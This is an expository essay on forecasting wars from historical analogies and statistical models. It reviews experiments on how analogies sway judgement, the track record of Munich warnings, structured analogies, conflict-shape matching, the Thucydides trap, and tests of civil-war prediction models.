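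Experiments can isolate the effect of an analogy in a way that archives can't, because the researcher controls which past event people have in mind. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, gave 42 political science students an invented crisis in which a large state threatened a small one. Some versions had trivial details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others had details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War versions recommended stronger intervention. The study shows that an irrelevant resemblance can change advice, but it was small and the students had nothing at stake, so it doesn't show that this usually happens.

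In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) ran four later studies, with 1,282 people in total, on whether historical lessons change forecasts of real events. In the first two, participants read that either harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles in 1919 or appeasement at Munich had caused the Second World War. They then read an article that presented American policy on Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and divided 100 percent among three possible outcomes. If the lesson affected their forecasts, they would expect worse from Iran when American policy resembled the one blamed for the war.

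Across all four studies, the effect was only about a twelfth of a standard deviation and was not statistically significant. Among people who knew less about the current situation, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the second study, well-informed Britons who had read about Munich tended to predict the opposite of what its lesson suggests.

In the third study, participants who read that American air strikes in 1998 had provoked the attacks of 11 September 2001 reportedly expected less from Italy's part in the campaign against the Islamic State. But the paper's unadjusted averages show the opposite, so one set of figures is probably mislabelled. Even if all four studies' reported results are correct, they suggest that a comparison mainly sways people who know little else about the situation. The experiments cannot explain why the officials Khong studied relied on Korea even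 though they knew a great deal about Vietnam.

### Whether analogies persuade

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024), which reports three survey experiments with 4,444 Americans. Participants read about a crisis set in 2030 and the president's response. In one scenario, China invades Taiwan and the president proposes a strong military response. Some participants also read that he justified this by comparing the situation with Munich. In other scenarios, the president cited the Cuban missile crisis to defend a blockade of a Chinese base in Panama, or the Bosnian war to defend stopping mass killings in Myanmar.

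On average, compared with no justification, an analogy raised the share of respondents who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points and the share who expected the policy to succeed by 7.8 points. The analogy gave them no new information about Taiwan or China, so their forecasts changed without any change in the evidence. Favourable views of the president rose the most, by 14.2 points.

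When the president cited Vietnam or the American war in the Philippines as a reason not to overthrow Iran's government, confidence in his chosen policy, a limited strike on nuclear sites, did not rise significantly. Blair and colleagues suggest that this is because the two wars counted against the alternative but did not directly support the strike. In the Taiwan scenario, citing Munich worked better than appealing to the president's gut feeling, but no better than citing the advice of government experts.

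Analogies may persuade less in real speeches than in experiments about imaginary crises. Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *Your Past is my Present*, showed people in four countries excerpts from speeches by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that used analogies chosen for each country. Britons read about the Second World War, Americans about Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks, and Germans and Israelis about the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries, but support for aiding Ukraine rose only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little. The British, American and German participants may have already made up their minds about Ukraine, which people could not have done about an imaginary crisis in 2030.

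### The record of Munich

Munich is the easiest analogy to check, because people have used it so often and its prediction is fairly definite. President Truman stated that prediction in July 1950, when he asked Congress to support the defence of South Korea. He said that appeasement leads to further aggression and ultimately to war.

The prediction applies only when someone makes a concession. If a government stands firm, as Truman did, nobody learns what the aggressor would have done otherwise. The same is true of the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The useful cases are those in which critics warned of another Munich and the government went ahead with something they regarded as appeasement, or failed to prevent it:

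| Case | Warning | What followed | Did the prediction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | Nasser will drive the West out of the Arab world | Britain and France invaded, then withdrew. Nasser kept the canal, and Western influence shrank, but he did not conquer the region | Partly |
| Cuba, 1962 | A blockade without air strikes will lead to war | The Soviet Union removed its missiles | No |
| Vietnam, 1973–75 | Abandoning the South will bring a larger war | Laos and Cambodia also fell to communists, but the rest of the region did not, and there was no world war | No |
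| Crimea, 2014 | Russia will take more of Ukraine | Russia backed a war in the east and invaded on a large scale in 2022 | Yes |
| Iran, 2015 | Iran will use the nuclear deal to build a bomb | Inspectors reported that Iran kept to the limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the deal | Not while the deal lasted |

In a letter that Mumford quotes, the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, warned President Eisenhower that the seizure of the Suez Canal was the "opening gambit in a planned campaign". During the Cuban missile crisis, General Curtis LeMay, the air force chief of staff, told President Kennedy that a blockade was almost as bad as Munich.

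So the prediction held in one case out of five, or two if Suez counts. A forecaster who had given it a 90 percent chance each time would have a Brier score of 0.65, or 0.49 if Suez counts as a success. Both are much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50 percent. But these are famous cases picked by hand, and five are too few to estimate the rate precisely, since one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 percent. Cuba is also a debatable example, because Kennedy combined firmness with a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

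The pattern in the table is more useful than the rate. The warning was right about Crimea because Russia's aims went well beyond the peninsula, and wrong about Cuba because Khrushchev was willing to settle. Whether concessions bring more aggression depends mainly on how much the other side wants, which a forecaster doesn't know at the time. A leader who calls a crisis "another Munich" is already assuming that the opponent's aims are unlimited, so the comparison adds little to the prediction.

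### 1914 as a warning

People who invoke 1914 usually want to prevent a war that nobody intends. Kennedy, the best-known example, had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War, and had it in mind during the Cuban missile crisis. We can't know whether 1914 was a good forecast in 1962, because leaders who heed a warning may prevent the war that would have confirmed it. The lesson may have been useful even though many historians now reject the idea that Europe stumbled into war.

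A crisis can also attract several analogies at once. In October 2017, when North Korea was testing missiles that might reach the United States, CNAS (2017), a Washington research institute, described a contest among foreign policy thinkers to find the perfect analogy. Graham Allison saw a Cuban missile crisis in slow motion. Robert Litwak agreed but also brought up 1914. John Bolton, a former ambassador to the United Nations, preferred the German naval threat of 1941, which Roosevelt had answered by ordering the navy to shoot on sight. The missile crisis comparison supports bargaining, the 1914 comparison supports restraint, and the 1941 comparison supports attack. The following June, President Trump met Kim Jong Un in Singapore. The missile crisis turned out to be the closest match, but nothing in the three comparisons showed this in October 2017.

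Institude's 2026 paper *The Schlieffen Trap in East Asia* compares American planning for Taiwan and Korea with Germany's First World War plan to defeat France first and Russia second. It warns that a limited victory in one place could use up the forces needed in the other. This lesson is about how to fight two wars, so it is of little help in predicting whether either will start.

Foreign Affairs' *Iran as Vietnam, Ukraine as Korea* made a firmer prediction about the American war with Iran. Two months into the fighting, it argued that the Trump administration had already passed through all the stages of Johnson's Vietnam policy and that, if that pace held, the intervention would be over in another few months. Unlike most analogies, this one gives a rough date, but it gives no probability, and the condition about pace makes it hard to prove wrong. It also forecasts how a war will end, for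 which there are many more precedents than for how a particular crisis will begin.

### Listing likenesses and differences

Defenders of analogy point out that there is nothing but the past to reason from. A base rate is also a comparison with the past, and so is a statistical model, which estimates the weight of each factor from old cases. The choice is between one case that comes to mind and many cases chosen by a rule. Green and Armstrong's structured analogies fall somewhere in between.

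The political scientist Richard Neustadt and Ernest May accepted that officials would keep reasoning from single cases, and tried to improve how they did it. *Thinking in Time* (1986) recommends that officials start with the present, separating what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. Before discussing what to do, they should write down how the present resembles and differs from each past case that comes to mind. Finally, they should ask what new facts would change their minds.

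In April 2025, critics of President Trump's proposal that Ukraine give up territory for peace warned of another Munich. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025), published by an Australian defence institute, objects that anyone who draws the comparison is deciding that the differences do not matter, such as the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. It thinks the Munich view of Ukraine is defensible, but only with an argument about what caused what in 1938. Neustadt and May's list makes it easier to see what that argument has to cover:

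| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| A dictatorship claims land partly on behalf of people who share its language | Russia has nuclear weapons |
| Outside powers press the victim to give up land to secure peace | Ukraine had already fought for three years, while Czechoslovakia gave way without a battle |
| The aggressor had broken earlier promises | Russia's army had suffered very heavy losses, while Germany's was growing |

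Fortified land is a more important similarity than those in the table. The land that Czechoslovakia gave up in 1938 contained its border fortifications, and without them it could not resist when Hitler took the rest of the country five months later. Under an American peace plan of November 2025, Ukraine would withdraw from the part of the Donetsk region that it still held, which includes some of its strongest defensive lines. If losing the fortifications made the second German attack so easy, the comparison with Munich is much stronger for that plan than for one that freezes the current front. An official could therefore treat the withdrawal clause as the new fact that Neustadt and May ask for, and forecast a higher chance of another Russian attack if the clause stays in the agreement and a lower chance if it is dropped.

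## Turning analogies into forecasts by a fixed procedure

With Neustadt and May's list of likenesses and differences, officials must still decide how much each item counts and what forecast follows. They can adjust the weights until the comparison supports the policy they already prefer. A fixed procedure limits that freedom because the forecaster chooses the rule before knowing what answer it will give.

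Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who belonged to a team designing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. The team's members expected to finish their proposal in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the most experienced member to think of similar projects. The man recalled that about 40 percent of those teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The expert had known about the similar projects but had not used them until Kahneman asked.

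### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong's method, structured analogies, has five steps:

1. **Describe the target case.** An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the situation and, where possible, a list of ways it could end.
2. **Choose experts.** The administrator recruits people who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
3. **List analogies.** Each expert describes as many past cases as possible, without worrying yet about how similar they are.
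4. **Rate them.** The expert notes the likenesses and differences, scores each case from 0 (no similarity) to 10 (high similarity), and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to how the past case ended.
5. **Derive the forecast.** The administrator applies a rule. In Green and Armstrong's test, the forecast was the outcome of the case with the highest score.

One completed form concerns a hostile bid by one American telephone company for another:

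| Past case | Similarity | Outcome it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Bank takeover | 8 | The bid succeeds at about the price offered |
| Merger of government agencies | 4 | The bid succeeds at a much higher price |
| Merger of two facilities | 3 | The bidder buys only the mobile phone business |

The rule forecasts that the bid will succeed at about the price offered. The description closely matches Alltel's 2001 bid for CenturyTel, which ended with Alltel buying only the mobile business. The case the expert rated least similar therefore had the right outcome.

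An administrator could instead divide 100 percent in proportion to the scores, which gives 53, 27 and 20 percent. Averaged over the four listed outcomes (the fourth was that the bid would fail), that forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, against 0.50 for being certain of the top-rated outcome. But giving all four outcomes equal chances would have scored 0.19, better than either.

### The test on eight disputes

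Green and Armstrong tried the method on the eight disputes that Green used to test role-play. They recruited experts by email, mostly through mailing lists for specialists in conflict, employment relations and forecasting. They discarded eight responses from experts who had recognised a dispute. These are the average shares of correct forecasts:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing at random | – | 28 percent |
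| Experts without analogies | 106 | 32 percent |
| Experts' own forecasts after rating analogies | 94 | 42 percent |
| Structured analogies, using the rule | 97 | 46 percent |
| Rule, with two or more analogies | 44 | 56 percent |
| Rule, with two or more analogies and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60 percent |

The rule did better than the experts' own judgement, partly because some experts ignored their analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of their own analogies. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule would have been right 45 percent. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all the analogies, but none was more than 40 percent accurate.

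The gap between 46 and 32 percent has a one-tailed P value of 0.04, so if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large in favour of analogies would occur 4 percent of the time. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles the figure to 8 percent, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They first sent equal numbers of each kind of request, but few people answered the requests for analogies, which took more work, so most of their later requests were for analogies. The two groups may therefore have differed in knowledge or diligence. The 106 forecasts without analogies also include 44 by experts who were asked for analogies and couldn't think of any. Including them probably did not bias the comparison in favour of analogies, because these experts were right 34 percent of the time, slightly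 more often than the rest.

The 60 percent figure is less secure. It depends on 23 forecasts and is the best result from several ways of dividing the data. Experts with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, but direct experience of the past case did seem to help. Such experience is hard to find for wars between great powers, because few people now alive took part in the decisions that led to one.

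In the Euphrates dispute between Syria and Iraq, the only one between states, 92 percent of the 12 forecasts made with structured analogies were right, against 50 percent of the eight made without analogies. A gap that large in favour of analogies would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. The eight experts without analogies had been asked for some and had recalled none, so the comparison is between experts who could think of a similar dispute and experts who could not.

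It was also the only one of the eight in which war was a possible answer, and it ended peacefully. So this test, like the role-play test, doesn't show whether the method can recognise a crisis that will end in war.

In the nurses' pay dispute, structured analogies did worse than unaided judgement, with 57 percent correct against 73 percent. All three experts who were asked for analogies and recalled none were right, while those who recalled two or more did worse than those who recalled one. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that extra cases do not always help. Across all eight disputes, structured analogies were correct 46 percent of the time, well below the 62 percent for role-players.

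### Later tests

A 2018 review by Armstrong and Green found that structured analogies reduced forecasting errors by 40 percent on average across ten comparisons from three studies. Neither of the later tests described here involved a conflict. Both simplified the method by letting the experts make the final forecast instead of using a fixed rule, although the rule had been more accurate than the experts in the original test.

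In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 40 experts about two government schemes, one to subsidise students' laptops and one to teach parents about internet safety. The half who used analogies had an average percentage error 8.4 percent lower than the other half, but did worse on two of the five questions. A group of five experts who shared their analogies over dinner cut the error by 54 percent, but one group is too few to tell how much of that came from the discussion.

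In Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami's *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, business students forecast how far a disguised space mission would achieve its goals. They chose from five answers, so random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The students were right 22.6 percent of the time without analogies and 27.3 percent with them. The same students took part in both rounds, and the percentages fit 12 correct answers out of 53 and 12 out of 44, so the improvement may only reflect who dropped out. Groups that discussed the question did much better, at 57 percent, but there were only seven or eight groups.

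### Matching sequences of events

Computers can search for past cases and score how similar they are to the current one, if the cases are recorded as numbers, such as weekly counts of threats or attacks. This avoids relying on experts who recall only the most memorable crises, but it leaves out anything nobody has counted, including what leaders want.

In *Predicting Intra-State Conflict Onset* (2011), D'Orazio, Yonamine and Schrodt used more than two million events that a program had extracted from news reports about 29 Asian countries from 1998 to 2010. For each week, they counted cooperative and hostile words and deeds between governments and rebels, and between rebels and others. They compared the 12 weeks before each of 53 outbreaks of domestic conflict with about 100 twelve-week periods followed by continued peace.

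One of their two measures was the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. For example, the distance from "threat, talks, attack" to "talks, attack, attack" is two, because one must delete the threat and add an attack at the end. The other was the Euclidean distance, which compares the sequences position by position.

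The periods before peace closely resembled one another, but the periods before conflict differed both from these and from one another. D'Orazio and colleagues therefore built an average peaceful sequence and measured how far each new sequence departed from it, rather than looking for a typical sequence leading to war. Their forecasts one and two months ahead were more than 75 percent accurate on cases outside the data used to build them.

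That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. If the test cases had the same mix of 53 outbreaks and 100 peaceful periods, someone who always forecast peace would have been right 65 percent of the time. In the real world outbreaks are much rarer, so false alarms would far outnumber correct warnings. The main finding still matters for historical analogy, because if the paths to conflict have little in common, whether a situation closely resembles the weeks before one particular war is a poor guide to whether war is coming.

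### Matching the shape of a conflict

Thomas Chadefaux, a political scientist at Trinity College Dublin, forecasts conflict by comparing how monthly deaths rise and fall in different sequences. The method in *A shape-based approach to conflict forecasting* (2022) averaged what had followed every past sequence, giving more weight to those most similar to the current one. It had a lower average squared error than the benchmark in a forecasting competition, but the dissimilar sequences flattened its forecasts even with small weights.

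A newer version, called ShapeFinder, keeps only the closest matches. Thomas Schincariol developed it with Hannah Frank and Chadefaux, and describes it in *The Geometry of Instability* (2026):

1. Take a country's monthly deaths over the last ten months, and rescale them so that only the pattern matters and not the number of deaths.
2. Compare this sequence with every run of eight to twelve months in the records of all countries since 1989.
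3. Keep the runs below a set distance, raising the limit until there are at least five.
4. Look up what happened in the 12 months after each match, and group the similar continuations together.
5. Use the average of the largest group as the forecast.

The distance measure is *dynamic time warping*, which allows for conflicts that follow the same course at different speeds. For example, the sequences A (1, 2, 3, 2, 1) and B (2, 3, 2, 0.5, 1) both rise and then fall, but B peaks earlier. The Euclidean distance compares numbers in the same position. It is the square root of the sum of their squared differences, √(1 + 1 + 1 + 2.25 + 0) = 2.29.

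Dynamic time warping lets one number in a sequence pair with several consecutive numbers in the other, as long as the pairs stay in order. The first two numbers of A both pair with the 2 at the start of B, so the peaks line up. The last 1 in A pairs with both the 0.5 and the 1 in B. The only remaining differences are 1 and 0.5, so the distance falls to √1.25 ≈ 1.12. Dynamic time warping can also compare A with a shorter sequence such as 1, 3, 1, for which the Euclidean distance is undefined.

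Schincariol, Frank and Chadefaux tested ShapeFinder on 2022 and 2023 against the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a leading system that combines many models. ShapeFinder was about as accurate on average and better at anticipating rises and falls. Combining the two gave a lower squared error than either alone. ShapeFinder tended to forecast too many deaths where the recent record had little variation.

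The program cannot forecast the outbreak of a new war. If a country has had no conflict deaths in the last ten months, the program forecasts none for the next 12 months. That was right in 86 percent of such cases, but there were deaths in the other 14 percent. Schincariol writes that no existing model, including VIEWS, has proved able to forecast onsets reliably. Also, most of the conflicts in the data are civil wars.

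Another weakness is that the same shape can describe very different events. After rescaling, a conflict that alternates between no deaths and 1,000 a month looks identical to one that alternates between none and one, though Schincariol finds that such mismatches are rare in practice. Errors in the records can also distort the shape. An earlier version of the Uppsala data put 30,000 deaths in Ethiopia on a single day when they had occurred over five months, which would have created a false spike.

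In *The geometry of conflict* (2026), Schincariol extends the method to where deaths occur, using a grid of squares about 55 kilometres wide at the equator. This version uses the *earth mover's distance*, the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another, with deaths taking the place of earth. It forecast deaths in Africa and the Middle East more accurately than VIEWS. On the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, seven squares had more than seven deaths, while VIEWS forecast 19 such squares and ShapeFinder forecast eight.

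### The Thucydides trap

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known forecast from a list of past cases, which concerns the United States and China. He named the Thucydides trap after the Greek historian's claim that the rise of Athens, and the fear it caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. In a 2015 article in *The Atlantic* and his 2017 book *Destined for War*, he lists 16 cases since about 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. He does not think war between the two countries is inevitable, but he considers it much more likely than most people realise.

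The four peaceful cases are Portugal and Spain in the late fifteenth century, Britain and the United States in the early twentieth, the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since the 1990s. Including them avoids the worst form of selection on the outcome, but the 75 percent rate still depends on what Allison counts as a case. In 2013 he counted 11 wars in 15 cases.

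Joseph Nye, Allison's colleague at Harvard, asked whether Britain and Germany should count once or twice. Britain, then the leading power, did not fight to stop Prussia from uniting Germany in 1871, but it went to war with Germany in 1914. Other cases arguably should not count at all. Russia was not overtaking Britain or France before the Crimean War, and Japan's economy was far smaller than America's when it attacked Pearl Harbor. If Japan counts as a rising rival in 1941, it arguably should count again in the 1980s, when its economy was much closer to America's and the two countries were allies. China also overtook Japan as Asia's largest economy in 2010 without a war.

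| List of cases | Wars | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allison's list | 12 | 16 | 75 percent |
| With Britain and Germany in 1871 added | 12 | 17 | 71 percent |
| With Japan in the 1980s and China in 2010 added as well | 12 | 19 | 63 percent |
| Allison's list without the Crimean and Pacific wars | 10 | 14 | 71 percent |
| Only Allison's cases since 1945 | 0 | 2 | 0 percent |

Small changes to the list therefore leave the rate well above half, but changing the definition affects it far more. In a 2009 article on the general theory that shifts in power cause wars, Lebow and Benjamin Valentino found that such shifts were rare among the leading powers, mostly peaceful, and more often the result of wars than the cause. David Kang and Xinru Ma argued in 2018 that such theories rest mainly on European history and fit East Asia's poorly.

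The First World War is a doubtful case too. Allison codes it as a war between a rising Germany and a ruling Britain. But the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and the rising power that most worried German leaders was Russia.

### What the rate could say about the United States and China

Even if Allison's 75 percent is right for his 16 cases, the 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from 48 to 93 percent. The figure also has no time limit, because the shifts in power on his list lasted for decades. A 75 percent risk spread evenly over 50 years gives a 24 percent chance of war in any one decade. Over 30 years it gives 37 percent a decade, and over 100 years, 13 percent. Without a time limit, the forecast is also almost impossible to score, since peace in 2040 would not prove it wrong.

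Under Green and Armstrong's rule, the forecast would depend on which case an expert rated closest. An expert who chose Britain and Germany before 1914 would forecast war, while one who chose the Cold War, because both sides had nuclear weapons and one of them was the United States, would forecast peace. Nuclear weapons are probably the most important difference between today's rivalry and most of the cases on Allison's list. Both of his cases since 1945 ended peacefully, but two cases are too few to show how much nuclear weapons have reduced the risk of war.

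## How far statistical models and forecasters have predicted wars

Allison's list has only 16 cases, whereas the statistical models that political scientists use to forecast wars draw on thousands. Good human forecasters also look for large groups of comparable cases before they consider the details of one. Some scholars doubt that either models or human forecasters can predict the outbreak of war very well, because they think it depends partly on chance.

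### Why war might be unpredictable in principle

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that nobody can predict which crises will become wars, because governments fight only when they cannot foresee the war themselves. (The error term is the part of an outcome that a statistical model leaves unexplained.) He builds on a 1995 article by James Fearon about why rational governments ever fight. The argument has five steps:

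1. War costs both sides lives and money, so both would gain by agreeing beforehand to the settlement that the war would bring.
2. Governments can allow for anything they both know, such as the size of their armies, when they bargain. Known facts therefore affect the terms of a settlement but do not explain why anyone fights.
3. A war needs something that one side does not know, such as how much the other is willing to suffer. The other side cannot settle the matter by saying so, because a weak government would gain by making the same claim.
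4. The same uncertainty exists in crises that end peacefully. If some visible sign distinguished them from the crises that end in war, governments would notice it and change their demands.
5. Whatever decides between war and peace in a particular crisis is therefore hidden from the governments beforehand, and very probably from researchers too.

Gartzke compares a crisis to a game of poker. If the players could see each other's cards, nobody would bet on a losing hand.

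He illustrates the argument with two states that have to divide $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each $20, so fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each. Any division that gives each state at least $30 is at least as good for both as war. He then supposes that state A does not know what war would cost state B, and that any amount from zero to $50 is equally likely. A demands a share, and B either accepts or fights.

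| A demands | B fights if war costs it less than | Chance of war | What A gets on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0 | 0 | $50.00 |
| $65 | $15 | 30 percent | $54.50 |
| $75 | $25 | 50 percent | $52.50 |

In 1999 Gartzke calculated that A's best demand was $75, which makes war as likely as peace. He concluded that even the best predictions of which crises become wars would be right about as often as a coin toss. Coletta and Gartzke acknowledged in *Testing War in the Error Term* (2003) that he had left out A's own cost of fighting. With that cost included, A's best demand is $65 and the chance of war is 30 percent. In general, the chance of war is ½ − 10/*C*, where *C* is the highest cost that B might face. If *C* is $25, the chance is 10 percent, and if *C* is $20 or less, there is no war.

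Coletta and Gartzke thought that this made the theory harder to test, because researchers who cannot measure the costs of war will not know how often to expect it. The correction is more encouraging for forecasters. In the example, the chance of war rises to 40 percent if war would cost A only $10, and falls to 10 percent if it would cost A $40. Forecasters who could tell these crises apart would know that war was four times as likely in one as in the other, though they could not be sure how either would end.

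The argument also depends on governments being right on average. Gartzke accepts that if leaders keep making the same mistake, outsiders who know about it can predict better than the leaders. Zagare thinks that Vienna and Berlin made such a mistake about Russia in July 1914, but an outsider would have had to recognise it at the time.

Another objection is that a state may fight even when neither side is hiding anything, because it expects its rival to grow stronger and does not trust the rival's promises. The standard example is the German generals' fear of Russia before 1914. Gartzke replies that such a war could end only when one side could not continue, and that governments would foresee this and avoid it in all but extreme cases. He may be right that these wars would therefore be rare and very destructive, but they are also the wars that people most want to predict.

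Gartzke sees some use in forecasting. Most pairs of states have no serious quarrel or no means of fighting each other, and theories of war are good at identifying these pairs. He also accepts that someone with access to a government's secrets might predict a war. Chadefaux (2017), in *Conflict forecasting and its limits*, treats the limits of prediction as an open research question. If forecasts fail because of poor models and data, they should gradually improve, but if parts of a conflict are inherently unpredictable, they will stop improving at some point.

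### Scenarios in place of predictions

In *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argue that political science should resemble evolutionary biology more than physics. Biologists can explain how a species came about, but they do not try to predict which species will appear next. People also learn from past events and react to predictions, so a pattern that held in one period may not hold in the next.

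The four political scientists recommend writing scenarios, several different stories about how the future might develop. The analyst first separates what is fairly certain from the uncertainties that matter most, then combines these into a few stories and lists the early events that would point to each. For a border dispute between two nuclear powers, talks might resume in one story, a clash might stay local in another, and an accident at a missile base might draw in the leaders in a third. The analyst then watches for these signs and revises the stories as events rule some out.

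Scenarios are most useful when nothing comparable has happened before. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives the example of the first nuclear weapons, for which the futurist Herman Kahn wanted scenarios to supply "ersatz experience". It also notes that years of reports and war games about pandemics did not prepare the United States for COVID-19, so a good scenario does not ensure that anyone acts on it.

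Scenarios also have no Brier score unless someone attaches probabilities to them. Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, in *International studies in an unpredictable world*, separate predictive generalisations from predictions about concrete situations, and scenarios are a way to make the second kind. But Tetlock and Lebow found that when people attach probabilities to vivid stories, the separate estimates tend to add up to too much. Analysts can limit this by putting probabilities on the early signs, which occur more often than wars and show sooner whether the analysts' judgement is good.

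### Whether the past covers the question

Statistical models will produce an answer even when the data cannot support one. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, show this by fitting a straight line and a curve to the same invented data. The two agree almost perfectly where there are data, but further away one rises steeply while the other falls. Nothing in the data shows which is right, so the forecast there depends on the researcher's choice of model.

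To detect this, they check whether a question lies inside the *convex hull* of the past cases. With two variables, the cases are like nails in a board, and the hull is like a rubber band stretched around them. Answering a question inside the band requires *interpolation*, which means filling a gap between known cases, while answering one outside it requires *extrapolation*, which is much less reliable. The same test works with any number of variables.

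They also measure how far a new case is from each past one. For *K* variables, the distance between cases *i* and *j* is:

G² = (1/*K*) × Σ |*x*ᵢₖ − *x*ⱼₖ| ÷ *r*ₖ

To find the distance between two cases, one takes their difference on each variable *k*, divides it by *r*ₖ, and averages the results. Here *r*ₖ is the gap between the variable's highest and lowest values in the data. A distance of 0.3 means that the two cases differ, on average, by 30 percent of a variable's range.

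Suppose that a forecaster wants the risk of war between two nuclear powers and has data on four earlier pairs of rivals. In this invented example, pairs W, Y and Z fought and pair X did not:

| Pair | Trade, as a percentage of the smaller economy | Weaker side's strength, as a percentage of the stronger's | Both have nuclear weapons | Distance from the new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 6 | 76 | no | 0.60 |
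| X | 0 | 90 | yes | 0.33 |
| Y | 0 | 62 | no | 0.53 |
| Z | 3 | 20 | no | 0.50 |
| New pair | 3 | 55 | yes | – |

For W, the distance is (3/6 + 21/70 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.60, counting nuclear weapons as 1 and their absence as 0. Even the closest case, X, is a third of the maximum possible distance away.

Each of the new pair's values falls within the range of the past ones, but the combination lies outside the hull. Every point inside the hull is a weighted average of past cases, and any average that includes W, Y or Z has a nuclear value below 1. Only X shares the new pair's nuclear value of 1, and X differs from it in trade and strength. These four cases are compatible with a model in which nuclear weapons make war impossible and with one in which they halve the risk.

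If the forecaster leaves out nuclear weapons, the new pair falls inside the hull, and the closest case becomes Z, which fought. The test's result therefore depends on which variables the forecaster thinks matter, just as the base rate for a trigger depends on how the forecaster describes the trigger. A question may pass the test and still get a wrong answer because the forecaster left out an important variable.

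King and Zeng tried the test on data that political scientists often use to study democracy. Asking what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 requires extrapolation, because no past autocracy resembled Canada closely enough. Asking the same about Poland in 1990 requires only interpolation. They then reversed the type of government in 5,814 cases, each covering one country in one year. Only 28.4 percent of the altered cases were inside the hull and so required only interpolation.

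Forecasters have few conflicts between nuclear powers to learn from, among them the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. A large war between the United States and China would be much less like anything in the data, so a precise probability for it mostly reflects the assumptions of whoever calculated it.

### How models do on wars they have not seen

Most statistical work on the causes of war looks for factors that are *statistically significant*, meaning that their apparent effect is unlikely to be a coincidence. Such a factor can still be of little use to a forecaster. If it raises the yearly risk of war from 1 to 1.5 percent, thousands of observations may firmly establish the effect, but the forecast for any one country barely changes. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) examined two leading models of civil war and found that focusing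 on significance could be very misleading. They thought that research would get little further than naming national income and population as the main factors unless it tested its predictions on new cases.

Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, carried out such a test on a well-known model that Fearon and David Laitin had published in 2003. They fitted it to data up to 1999 and used it to forecast the 33 civil wars that began from 2000 to 2009. These are the results when a forecast above the cut-off counts as a warning:

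| Cut-off | Onsets predicted, out of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 0 |
| 30 percent | 3 | 26 |
| 10 percent | 15 | 256 |
| 5 percent | 21 | 508 |

The model's Brier score was 0.029, where 0 is perfect. Someone who forecast a 2.5 percent chance of war in every case would have scored slightly better, at 0.0245. That is roughly how often a war began, given the approximately 1,310 forecasts implied by the published figures.

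The test was harsher than it needed to be. Ward and colleagues let each country's probability of war build up over the years without one, so Nigeria's rose from 15 percent in 2000 to 54 percent in 2004. The 54 percent is the chance of at least one war in five years, but they compared it with what happened in 2004 alone, which inflated the number of false alarms. Yearly probabilities would have produced fewer false alarms but also caught fewer wars, because the model rarely gave any country a high risk in a single year.

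Results are much better when the question is whether a country will be at war and not whether a new war will start. In 2011, researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo published forecasts of civil war for every country up to 2050. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, compared those for 2010 to 2018 with what happened:

| Cut-off | New civil wars predicted, 2000–09 | Countries at war predicted, 2010–18 |
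|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 percent | 9 percent | nearly 70 percent |

The two columns come from different models and periods, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. The second column includes wars already under way, which are easier to predict because most continue from one year to the next. False alarms were also rare, at 0.6 percent for the higher cut-off and 3.5 percent for the lower.

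The Oslo forecasts included the conflict in Burkina Faso but missed the wars in Libya and Syria in 2011, which followed the political upheavals of the Arab Spring. Nygård and colleagues say that their model can often predict that a war will occur but not when. A fuller evaluation, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, found that the model also missed some important shifts between regions.

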